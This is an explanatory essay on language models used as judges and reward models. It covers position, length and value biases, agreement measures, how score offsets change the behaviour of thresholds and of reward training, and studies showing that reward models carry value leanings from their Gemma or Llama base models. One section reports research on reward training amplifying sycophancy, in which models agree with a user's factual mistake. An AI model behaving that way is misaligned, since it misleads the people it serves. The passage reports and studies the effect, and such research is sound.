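# Do Language Models Used as Judges Pass On Their Own Values?

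## What it means for a model that judges situations to carry values

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Most people know these models as assistants that write, but developers also use them as judges. The model reads an answer, a comment or a conversation and returns a verdict, which other software acts on. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" when the model judges another model's output. Many of these verdicts, such as whether a remark is hostile or an answer is harmful, depend partly on one's values. A model that leans one way on such questions may pass that leaning on to every system that relies on it.

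Suppose a chat service is meant to stay calm when users get angry. A small model reads a user's message and returns "hostile, 0.7". Ordinary code then compares the number with a threshold and puts the service into a guarded mode. The code receives only the model's output, so if the user was merely blunt and 0.7 is too high, no later step can detect the error.

*Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes a real system of this kind. A small model scores each message for intensity, from 0 to 1, and for valence (how hostile or friendly the tone is), from −1 to +1. Fixed code uses those two scores and a measure of repetition to pick an instruction for the model that writes the reply, such as to answer the evidence and not mirror the hostility. Sharma deliberately gave the code no text, because a user cannot persuade a component that receives no words. The code therefore depends entirely on the small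 model for its information about intensity and valence. The small model is one of Anthropic's Claude models, and Sharma concedes that its scores could be "an Anthropic-flavored reading" of tone.

An *appraiser* is a model that reads a situation and returns a verdict, label or number that another component acts on. That component is the *controller*, which may be a threshold rule, a feedback loop, or a training procedure that optimises the score. A *judge* is an appraiser that assesses a text or an action, usually another model's answer.

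### Where models appraise

Judging began as a cheap way to evaluate models. The judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a benchmark ranks the models by tallying these picks over many questions. The same verdicts can also be used as training data. As *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) points out, judges label the data from which new models learn, so a judge's biases may carry over into those models.

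A second role is applying rules to content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that classifies messages under whatever policy the developer writes. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a cruder case. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible is a classic borderline case under such a rule, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that the case was borderline.

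Some appraisers rate a situation for an agent while the agent is running. Examples are Sharma's appraiser and the companion agent in *PAIR* (2026), which estimates from a conversation how its user feels. A design can also combine rules with a running system. In *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), judges score models' answers against legal criteria such as data protection, and a router stops using any model whose score falls below a minimum.

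### How a language model becomes a judge

Before a model is used as a judge, it goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. In the process it picks up grammar, facts, and which acts people tend to praise or condemn. The developer then trains it to follow instructions, using examples of good replies and usually *preference data* (records of which of two answers a person or a model chose).

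A language model can be made into a judge in two ways. One is to write a prompt that asks for a verdict; Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call the result a generative judge. The other is to train the model further into a *reward model*, which learns from preference data to give an answer a single score. A training procedure then uses the score to improve another model. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe the usual way to build a reward model, which is to replace a language model's text output with one number. The original language model is called the *base model*, and reward models differ depending on which one they were built from.

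Turning a language model into a judge can also bias its verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When told in the prompt that most people favoured the worse answer, the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain. Two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra training or the new output format caused the increase.

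### Four ways a verdict can go wrong

People use "bias" for almost any bad verdict, which makes the literature hard to read.

Some bad verdicts are factual errors. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a judge that compares two answers on the square root of 36, one giving 6 and the other 7, each with a confident explanation, and picks 7. They don't call this a bias, because the judge lacks knowledge or reasoning and a more capable one would get it right.

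Verdicts can also vary because of noise, meaning that a model may give a different verdict when it is sent the same prompt again. When Lukassen and colleagues tested this with five language models from 2026, about 2 to 9% of verdicts changed on a set of varied user questions. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores for single answers also changed with the random seed. Noise does not consistently favour any side, so averaging over repeated runs reduces it.

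A *formal bias* is a systematic reaction to something that has no bearing on how well an answer does its task. The best-known example is position bias, where a judge changes its verdict because the two answers have switched places. Some verdicts also change when the same comparison is merely repeated, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share that change on repetition from the share that change after a swap. A judge that changes 10% of its verdicts after a swap and 3% on repetition has an excess of 7 points. The excess was 37 and 21 points for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 points for the five from 2026. This bias has therefore nearly disappeared from current language models, though all eight typed decision models still show it.

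The evidence on length, the other classic bias, is more mixed. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. All five of the 2026 models err the other way, often rejecting the better answer when it is padded. Yet Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length and verdict across 21 judges. Both results can be true, since Norman and colleagues used answers as models had written them, while Lukassen and colleagues added padding deliberately.

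Repeating the question does not reduce a formal bias. Norman and colleagues report that a small model, Qwen 3 8B, reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.992) but had the worst position bias in the group. The list of such biases is also still open. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, had one model propose new candidate biases and test them on another. They kept between 14 and 48 per judge, including a preference for novel information, but their threshold was low because any rise in the error rate was enough. Researchers also study own-family preference, the extra support a judge gives to answers from its own *model family*, meaning one developer's line of models, such as Claude or GPT.

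That leaves *value bias*, a stable tilt in verdicts, measured against a stated standard, on questions whose answer depends on what one values. Hate speech moderation is a good place to look for it. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems on artificial sentences, each of which combined "all" or "some", a group and a hateful phrase. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, the systems were more consistent on race, gender and sexual orientation. They diverged more on groups that share a level of education, an interest or a social class, and varied widely on Christians. How much protection a social class should get from insult depends on values, not on facts or the layout of the sentence. A system that reliably gives such groups less protection than its operator's rules require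 has a value bias.

A judge's values are not always easy to distinguish from formal bias. When Zhou and colleagues put a short statement of race in front of the better answer, seven reward models reversed between 18 and 55% of their previously correct verdicts. Counting reversals does not show whether the models reacted to the person's race or to an odd extra sentence. To help separate the two, Lukassen and colleagues added a control note, "software engineer", which changed about as many verdicts in their typed decision models as notes about race, sex or religion did. They used different models and wording, so their result does not refute the first, but it shows that tests of this kind need a control note unrelated to the trait being tested.

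### Biased by what standard?

In a test for formal bias, the correct verdict is the same before and after the change being tested. Swapping the order of two answers, for example, doesn't affect which is better, so any change in the verdict beyond chance counts against the judge, regardless of anyone's values. With value questions, people can disagree about whether the verdict should change. If an insult is aimed at a profession instead of an ethnic group, some would say the verdict should change and others would say it shouldn't. Anyone who claims that a judge has a value bias therefore has to say what standard it deviates from.

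A written rule is the most convenient standard for checking a judge's verdicts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) includes two definitions of hate speech that match except that one has a final sentence exempting attacks on a person's traits, ideas or opinions, however offensive. If a judge flags a post that abuses someone for an opinion, it goes against the definition with the exemption but may be following the other one.

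When a rule doesn't settle a case, the developer's intention has to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that even after one picks a meaning, its boundary stays vague. A judge has to choose an interpretation to reach a verdict, and it usually gives the verdict without disclosing that choice. They call this "normative smuggling" because the model's criteria replace the user's while the verdict looks neutral. A developer who meant only physical harm could fairly object to a judge that counts reputational harm, even though the rule as written allows it.

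The third standard is a *reference pool*, the group of people whose judgments serve as the measure. In *PAIR* the measure is each user's own report, and the agent's estimates correlated with it at 0.68 for how pleasant the feeling was and at 0.54 for how much in control the user felt. People are probably the best authority on their own feelings, but there is no such authority on hate speech, and a pool of moderators may draw the line in a different place than a pool of people who receive the abuse.

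How a verdict will be used also matters. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) ties validity to the use of a score as well as to the scorer. For example, two moderation models might each be wrong on one post in ten. The first spreads its mistakes evenly, while the second makes nearly all of them on posts about one religion. They are equally accurate, but only the second model's errors make a comparison between religions unreliable.

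Disagreement with people does not by itself show that a model is wrong, because some tasks have no single correct rating. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) calls this rating indeterminacy; even one expert could defend several ratings of the same piece of work. A fairer test compares how often models agree with people to how often people agree with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) does this with five model judges and three human raters on the same questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, agreement between models and people reached 88% of the level among the people, but on two more subjective scales it reached only 58% and 66%. Ordinary human disagreement does not account for a shortfall of that size, so the models do seem to differ from these raters on subjective matters, though whose judgment is better remains open.

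Benchmarks can also overstate how well a judge performs, because they often merge several people's ratings into one label and score the judge against that. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that merging ratings often makes judges appear to match or surpass humans where the raters disagree. In a matched comparison, humans did better overall on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

### Measuring agreement

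The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters give the same label. Suppose a person and a model each label 100 messages, with this result:

| | Person: hostile | Person: not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: hostile** | 5 | 5 |
| **Model: not hostile** | 15 | 75 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 messages, but a model that answered "not hostile" every time would also score 80%.

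Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement one would expect if each rater handed out labels at random, at their own usual rates. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here 20% of the person's labels and 10% of the model's are "hostile", so p_e = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, and κ = 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. κ is exactly 0 for the model that never outputs "hostile" and 1 for perfect agreement.

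On MT-Bench, a common set of paired answers with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, ran from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance seems to explain only part of it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume for three labels, 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentages also leave out the cases that people called a tie, so they aren't directly comparable with the kappas, and this probably explains much of the remaining gap.

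Kappa also ignores the direction of disagreement, and this limitation matters more for value bias. If we swap the two raters in the table, so that the model flags 20 messages and the person 10, kappa is still 0.23. But the original model misses three quarters of the messages the person finds hostile, while the swapped one flags twice as many messages as the person does. A controller would behave very differently depending on which model it relied on, so we need to know whether the model flags more or fewer messages than the person, and on what sort of message they disagree.

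### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence that a judge's verdicts favor certain values does not establish that the system using those verdicts picks up the same bias. Formal analysis can show how much a score must change before a given controller acts differently, but not how much scores change in practice. Training experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause, because the experimenter can change only the base model or only the judge and observe how the trained model behaves.

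Audits give many models the same fixed cases. They are good at finding leanings on particular moral or political questions, but they measure only the verdicts, not how those verdicts affect a system's behaviour. When tests give every judge the same written rules, differences in their verdicts can't come from different instructions, but they could still come from some judges reading the rules badly rather than from their values. Tracing the effect of a judge's values through to behaviour requires a running system and ideally an *appraiser swap*, an experiment that replaces only the appraiser and checks whether the system's behaviour changes.

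Comparing model families shows where their judgments differ. It cannot reveal a *shared bias*, one that all the families have, because the models agree on that question. Finding a shared bias requires comparing the models with people, and the result depends on which people are used.

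## How a tilt in a verdict changes what a controller does

Whether a biased score matters depends on what the controller does with it. To see why, it helps to split a score into parts:

score = v + c + f + j + e

Here v is the score the case deserves under the chosen standard, and the other four terms are errors. The bias c is common to models of every family, f is specific to one model family, and j is specific to the individual model. The noise e changes from call to call and averages to zero. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses nearly the same breakdown for panels of judges, but treats j and e as one term.

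### Averaging repeated calls

Suppose a developer sends the same message to the same model n times and takes the average. The first four terms are identical in every call, so the average is

v + c + f + j + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

If the noise has standard deviation σ and the calls are independent, the last term has standard deviation σ/√n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Averaging does not reduce the biases. Suppose a blunt message deserves 0.6, the model has a total bias of +0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single call will usually return something between 0.5 and 0.9. The average of 100 calls will usually land between 0.68 and 0.72, still about 0.1 above the score the message deserves.

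Averaging repeated scores is still often worthwhile. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each, and about 45% of the variation in single scores was rerun noise. But averaging reruns doesn't remove the differences between models, which can be larger than the noise within one. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores from one judge varied by about 0.05 (one standard deviation) over ten runs, while scores from three different judges varied by 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the metric.

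Taking the majority of a model's repeated votes has the same limit. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this with one small Qwen3 model on an adversarial benchmark. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote per item, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Across the Qwen3 models they tested this way, the correlation between errors on repeated votes was at least 0.94, so a second vote mostly repeated the first one's mistakes. Some of those mistakes surely come from a lack of ability rather than bias, but repeated voting does little to correct either.

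Averaging over several models of one family also shrinks j, and averaging over several families shrinks f. The gain may be small if the models err on the same cases. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about two independent ones. Averaging over models does not reduce c, since by definition they all have it.

### A threshold

The simplest controller acts whenever the score exceeds a fixed threshold. For example, if unbiased scores follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.15, a threshold of 0.7 is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the controller acts in about 9% of cases. Adding 0.1 to every score, a tenth of the scale, leaves the threshold only 0.67 standard deviations above the new mean. The controller then acts in about 25% of cases, nearly three times as many. Subtracting 0.1 instead would reduce interventions to about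 2% of cases.

Only cases with an unbiased score between 0.6 and 0.7 change, and they make up 16% of the total here. If nearly all messages scored either below 0.3 or above 0.8, the same offset would change almost nothing. So the damage depends on how many cases fall just below the threshold as well as on the size of the bias.

Offsets of about this size occur in practice. On the faithfulness metric in *MÖVE*, which runs from 0 to 1, Mistral-Large-3 gave a mean score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823 to the same outputs. In the illustration above, switching to a judge that scores 0.075 higher would raise the share of cases acted on from 9% to 20%. Faithfulness isn't a question of values, though, and the comparison doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

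A uniform offset is easy to correct by raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. Developers who set the threshold by looking at the appraiser's scores may do this without knowing about the offset. Moving the threshold doesn't work when the offset applies only to some content, because no single threshold is then right for both the affected content and the rest. Suppose the appraiser adds 0.1 to the scores of messages in one dialect, and a fifth of all messages are in that dialect. The controller now acts on 25% of those messages and 9% of the rest, so messages in the dialect account for about two fifths of all interventions.

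Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the original spread of 0.15 also puts more scores far from the mean, which raises the share above 0.7 from 9% to about 13%. Averaging repeated calls would reverse that increase but would not reduce the offset, and a controller that adds up scores over a conversation would add up the offset too.

### A ranking

A controller that picks the better of two answers uses only the difference between their scores. If the appraiser adds the same b to both, then

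(v₁ + b) − (v₂ + b) = v₁ − v₂

and the bias disappears. A judge that is uniformly harsh therefore ranks exactly as well as a lenient one. If the bias depends on content, the difference becomes (v₁ − v₂) + (b₁ − b₂), and the order flips whenever the gap in bias is larger than the gap in merit and points the other way. For illustration, let a frank answer deserve 0.75 and a cautious one 0.70. A judge that adds 0.1 for caution puts the cautious answer first.

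Real judges' offsets do seem to vary with content. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 80 questions and score one another from 1 to 10. Three different models came first, depending on which model was judging. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the small model Qwen 2.5 7B more than a point below the panel's average, but scored each other only 0.71 and 0.23 below it. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on these general questions and one of the harshest on a benchmark of mental health support. A developer who measured its leniency on the first task and subtracted it from its scores on the second would have made those scores even harsher. These offsets are relative to the panel's average, so they don't include any bias that all five judges share, and a harsh score for a weak model may be right.

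A judge's tilt has more effect when the controller picks from more answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are cautious and half are frank, merit has the same distribution in both groups (with a standard deviation of 0.15), and the judge adds 0.1 to the score of each cautious answer. If the controller draws two answers and keeps the higher-scoring one, it keeps a cautious answer about 59% of the time. With sixteen draws, it does so about 77% of the time. The judge's bias hasn't changed, but the winner now comes from higher in the score range, where the extra 0.1 matters most.

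### Training on the score

In reward training, a model writes answers, a reward model or judge scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without any restraint, training that fully maximized the score would produce a model that gives only its top-scoring answer. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training.

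Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some question, π(y) for the new probability, and r(y) for the reward. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) KL(π, π₀)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The solution takes three steps.

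1. Since r(y) equals (1/β) log exp(βr(y)), one can merge the two terms into −(1/β) Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(βr(y)))].
2. The quantities π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper policy π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z. The objective becomes (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π, π*).
3. The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never above zero, and reaches zero only when π = π*. So π* is the best policy.

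In short, the new policy is proportional to the old one times exp(βr). Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. (They write β for the strength of the penalty, as do Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, so their β is the inverse of the one here.)

For two answers A and B, Z cancels and only the odds remain:

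π*(A)/π*(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] × exp(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose answers A and B are equally good and the starting model gives them equally often, but the reward for A is 0.2 too high. With β = 5, the odds of A over B become exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 73% of the time and B 27%.

As with a ranking, adding the same amount to every score has no effect. Rafailov and colleagues state the slightly stronger result that the amount added to the reward can differ from question to question without changing the best policy. A judge's harshness on questions about religion would therefore not affect this kind of training, provided it marks down all answers to the same question equally. The same judge could do a good deal of harm if its scores were compared with a threshold.

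### Values can enter twice

A value bias can enter the formula through either r or π₀. It can enter through π₀ because the starting model already favours some answers and the penalty keeps the new policy close to that model.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) works through a choice between two answers and shows that even a perfect reward doesn't remove the starting model's tilt. If that model favours A by 70 to 30 and a correct reward rates the answers as equal, the trained model keeps the same split. If the reward also has a bias of 0.2 towards A, with β = 5, A's share rises to 86%. A bias of the same size towards B would lower it to 46%, so the two tilts can offset each other.

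In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the starting model almost entirely determines the outcome. If it splits 99 to 1 between two answers, then at β = 5 the reward must favour the rarer answer by about 0.92 just to reach an even split. If the starting model never gives a particular answer, no reward can make the trained model give it.

The tilts in the starting model and the reward may well have a common source, because developers often build the reward model from the starting model itself, as Rafailov and colleagues note. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that regularisation, such as this penalty, "addresses only half the problem", because the reward model also has biases from its own base model. In the formula, tilts in the same direction multiply, so odds of 2.3 from the starting model and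 2.7 from the reward give odds of 6.3.

### When a bias fades and when it grows

The table shows the share of answer A after training when the reward is biased towards A by 0.2 and the answers have equal merit. The figures are illustrative and calculated from the formula.

| Share of A before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 36% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 98% |
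| 70% | 74% | 86% | 99% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.98% |

At moderate β, the shift is largest when the starting model gives answers with and without the favoured trait about equally often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers with the trait before training. The share therefore changes little when p is close to 0 or 1. Even a small change can matter if the trait is rare and harmful, because a rise from 1% to 2.7% means nearly three times as many bad answers.

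Whether training exaggerates the judge's tilt depends on β. Most reward models learn from pairwise choices under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). A reward gap of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a labeller who picks A 55% of the time. Starting from an even split, training with β = 1 reproduces the 55%, a smaller β brings it closer to 50%, and β = 5 raises it to 73%.

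The average bias can also mislead. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(βr) among the starting model's own answers. At large β, a few very high rewards dominate the average of exp(βr). If preachy answers get a reward of 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while plain answers always get 0.2, preachy answers score lower on average. With β = 1, their share falls from 50% to 49%. With β = 5, it rises to 85%, though an auditor who compared only mean scores would have predicted a fall.

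The size of the tilt in the reward depends on what share of the labels is biased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) examines this for human raters under stress. In one of its illustrations, stress affects a fifth of the labels and makes those labels 15 points more likely to favour a certain kind of answer, so the pooled preference moves by 3 points, from 50% to 53%. With β = 5, the trained model would then prefer such answers 65% of the time. When a single model does all the labelling, its tilt affects every label, so the full 15 points reach the reward and the same calculation gives 96%.

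Adding a few human labels to a model's labels removes little of the model's tilt. With 10,000 labels from the model and 500 from people, for example, about 95% of the tilt remains in the average. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that such a mixture does not in general correct the bias. They instead use the human labels to estimate the model's error, then subtract it.

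### The sizes have to come from measurement

The algebra gives the change in behaviour that a given bias would produce, but it can't establish that any real appraiser has a value bias, or how large one would be. The formula for reward training also describes an optimum that actual training only approximates.

The prediction about direction has at least passed a test, on a bias towards agreeing with the user. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more replies increased agreement on the questions where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on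 the others. Agreeing with a factual mistake is not a value bias in the sense used here, but the mechanism would be the same.

The shared bias c is the hardest term to measure because comparing models with one another can't reveal it. The usual remedy is to compare the panel with an outside reference, but Sunkavalli shows that if the reference has the same bias to the same degree, the calculation counts the bias as quality. He proposes a way to estimate how much a reference shares the judges' errors, assuming that the shared error affects every judge equally. Both real panels he tried, one of human raters and one of models from six providers, failed his check of that assumption. So the sum at the start of this argument is a simplification, because a bias that models share may be stronger in some than in others.

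## Training experiments: reward models keep values from their base models

Reward models are well suited to studying inherited values because a researcher can build two from different base models, train both on the same preference data and compare their scores. If the scores still differ, the difference comes from the base models or from chance. Christian and colleagues ran this experiment in 2026 with Llama and Gemma, the open model families of Meta and Google. The Llama and Gemma reward models started out with different leanings, and training on the same data narrowed the difference but often didn't remove it.

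### A political lean without a known source

Two years earlier, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models favour one side in politics. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and scored them with three public reward models. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

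These reward models were trained on preference data, so their left lean could have come from whoever labelled it. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using three sizes of the language model Pythia and four datasets of facts. They removed the political content they found, which was about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. Eleven of the twelve models still leaned left. Style could also explain the lean, since false statements and right-leaning ones might, for example, both contain more negations. But a simple model that learns only from short runs of words reproduced the lean on just one of the four datasets.

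The lean also depended on the topic. Both the public and the truth-trained models favoured the right-leaning side on taxes, and the truth-trained models also did so on the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues left the origin of the bias open but mention pretraining as a possible source. They could not have tested that idea with these models, because all twelve came from the Pythia family and there was no other family to compare.

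### Scoring every possible answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called *exhaustive token search*, which makes such comparisons easier. Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, emoji or bits of program code. Each model family has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. The researchers had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Sorting the scores ranks the whole vocabulary from best answer to worst.

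An ordinary survey of a language model has to deal with refusals, evasions and answers that change from one run to the next. Token search avoids these problems because a reward model returns a number for any text, but the answers can be only one token long.

The researchers searched for the text that scored highest and lowest in ten reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Two came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed by "felicity" and several more spellings of "love". The Llama-based model put three spellings of "freedom" first, ahead of "LOVE" and "LIFE", and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest-scoring text was mostly words for violence, along with slurs, in the Gemma-based model and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based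 model. Both models also put some words for minority groups near the bottom, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers of the preference data.

Two models are too few to generalize from, so the researchers also tested what predicts whether two reward models rank tokens similarly. Sharing a base model predicted similar token rankings when it was the only factor considered. When they added each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard, position was a much stronger predictor (a coefficient of 0.69, against 0.05 for the base model). The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five and all six Llama-based models ranked between tenth and twentieth. The 2025 data are therefore only weak evidence that reward models inherit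 values from their base models.

### Ten reward models and 54 questions

Christian and colleagues measured the models' values using word lists from psychology. Psychologists often sort people's concerns into *agency* and *communion*. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "friends" and "family". A published dictionary lists the words for each. Many of its entries are stems, such as "achiev", which the researchers completed by hand because an automatic search would have turned "win" into "winter". They used a second dictionary for five *moral foundations*, or kinds of moral concern: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

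The researchers also varied the question, using 54 versions. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combined three adjectives (such as "greatest" and "best"), three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word. For each reward model and question, the researchers recorded the median rank of the words on each list. The ten reward models were the same as in 2025, four built on Gemma and six on Llama.

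On the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to words like "love" would have ranked them highly under both questions.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, and values around 0.4 count as small to medium. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. So the two families overlap a great deal across the word lists as a whole. At the very top of the rankings, which has the most influence on a model trained to maximise the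 score, the contrast is easier to see:

| Average over the reward models of each family | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion words among the ten highest-scoring tokens | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens | 0 | 2.33 |
| Average rank of those communion words | 2.88 | 3.75 |
| Average rank of those agency words | none in the top ten | 6.67 |

Llama-based models lean towards agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models. Even their top ten contained more communion words than agency words, and the communion words ranked higher. The comparison involves no people, so it doesn't show which family is closer to what people value. But because the two families rank the words differently, any standard precise enough to say how these words should rank would find a value bias in at least one of them.

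The results for the moral foundations are weaker. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness relatively high, while the Gemma-based models did so for words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference on care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both questions, which seems to reflect a general tendency to score those words highly rather than a value. Christian and colleagues had found a similar tendency in 2025. Most of the ten models scored common words higher than rare ones, and for the "worst thing" question this remained true of eight models after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was.

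Some of the apparent difference between the Gemma and Llama families in the audit could be due to model size or training. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The ten models also came from only five developers, who used different data and methods.

### The same difference in the language models

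If the reward models inherited their leanings, the language models they came from should have them too. Christian and colleagues checked this with two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the probability each model gave to a word coming next after the question in place of a reward score. Among 82 agency and communion nouns, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

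The researchers found this difference between Gemma and Llama in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so it was present before anyone trained the models on instructions or preferences. It is unknown what in pretraining produced it, because Gemma and Llama differ in their pretraining text, architecture and vocabulary, and the researchers didn't vary these separately.

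The word lists could have missed larger differences, so Christian and colleagues also compared the models over the whole shared vocabulary by inverting the formula for reward training. Training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by exp(βr), where β is a constant, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For any two models, one can therefore calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second. If the first gives a word probability p and the second gives it q, that reward is proportional to log q − log p, plus a constant. One can thus treat the difference between Gemma and Llama as a reward model and rank words by it.

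The raw log difference has a practical flaw, which is that it is often largest for words that neither model would ever use. Suppose a junk token has a probability of one in a billion in the first model and one in a million in the second. The log difference is about 6.9. A word that rises from 10% to 50% changes the model's behaviour far more, but its log difference is only 1.6. The researchers therefore multiplied by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the *mixture-weighted log-ratio*:

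MWLR = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores about 0.000003 and the ordinary word about 0.48.

To check that this score detects real changes in values, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer the "best thing" questions with ten words from the authority list, such as "obedience", "tradition" and "hierarchy", then compared the copy with the original. When the test prompts had the same format as the training prompts, all ten words ranked in the top ten. Among the moral word lists, only the authority list had a score different from zero.

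The researchers then applied the score to the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. This is stronger evidence than the word lists, because the method did not direct the search towards agency or communion. When they compared each of the three Gemma 2 models with each of seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons. These comparisons are not fully independent, since they involve only ten models and one question, but they do show that the difference is not limited to two small models.

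The gap between the two words also grew with model size, with one exception. When each Gemma model was compared with the same Llama model, "Freedom" scored 0.50 for the smallest Gemma, 0.83 for the middle one and 1.29 for the largest. Since the Llama model didn't change, the larger Gemma models must have given "Freedom" a lower probability. This could reflect a stronger value, but the trend would also appear if larger models concentrated more of their probability on a single answer, whatever that answer was.

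### Training on identical data

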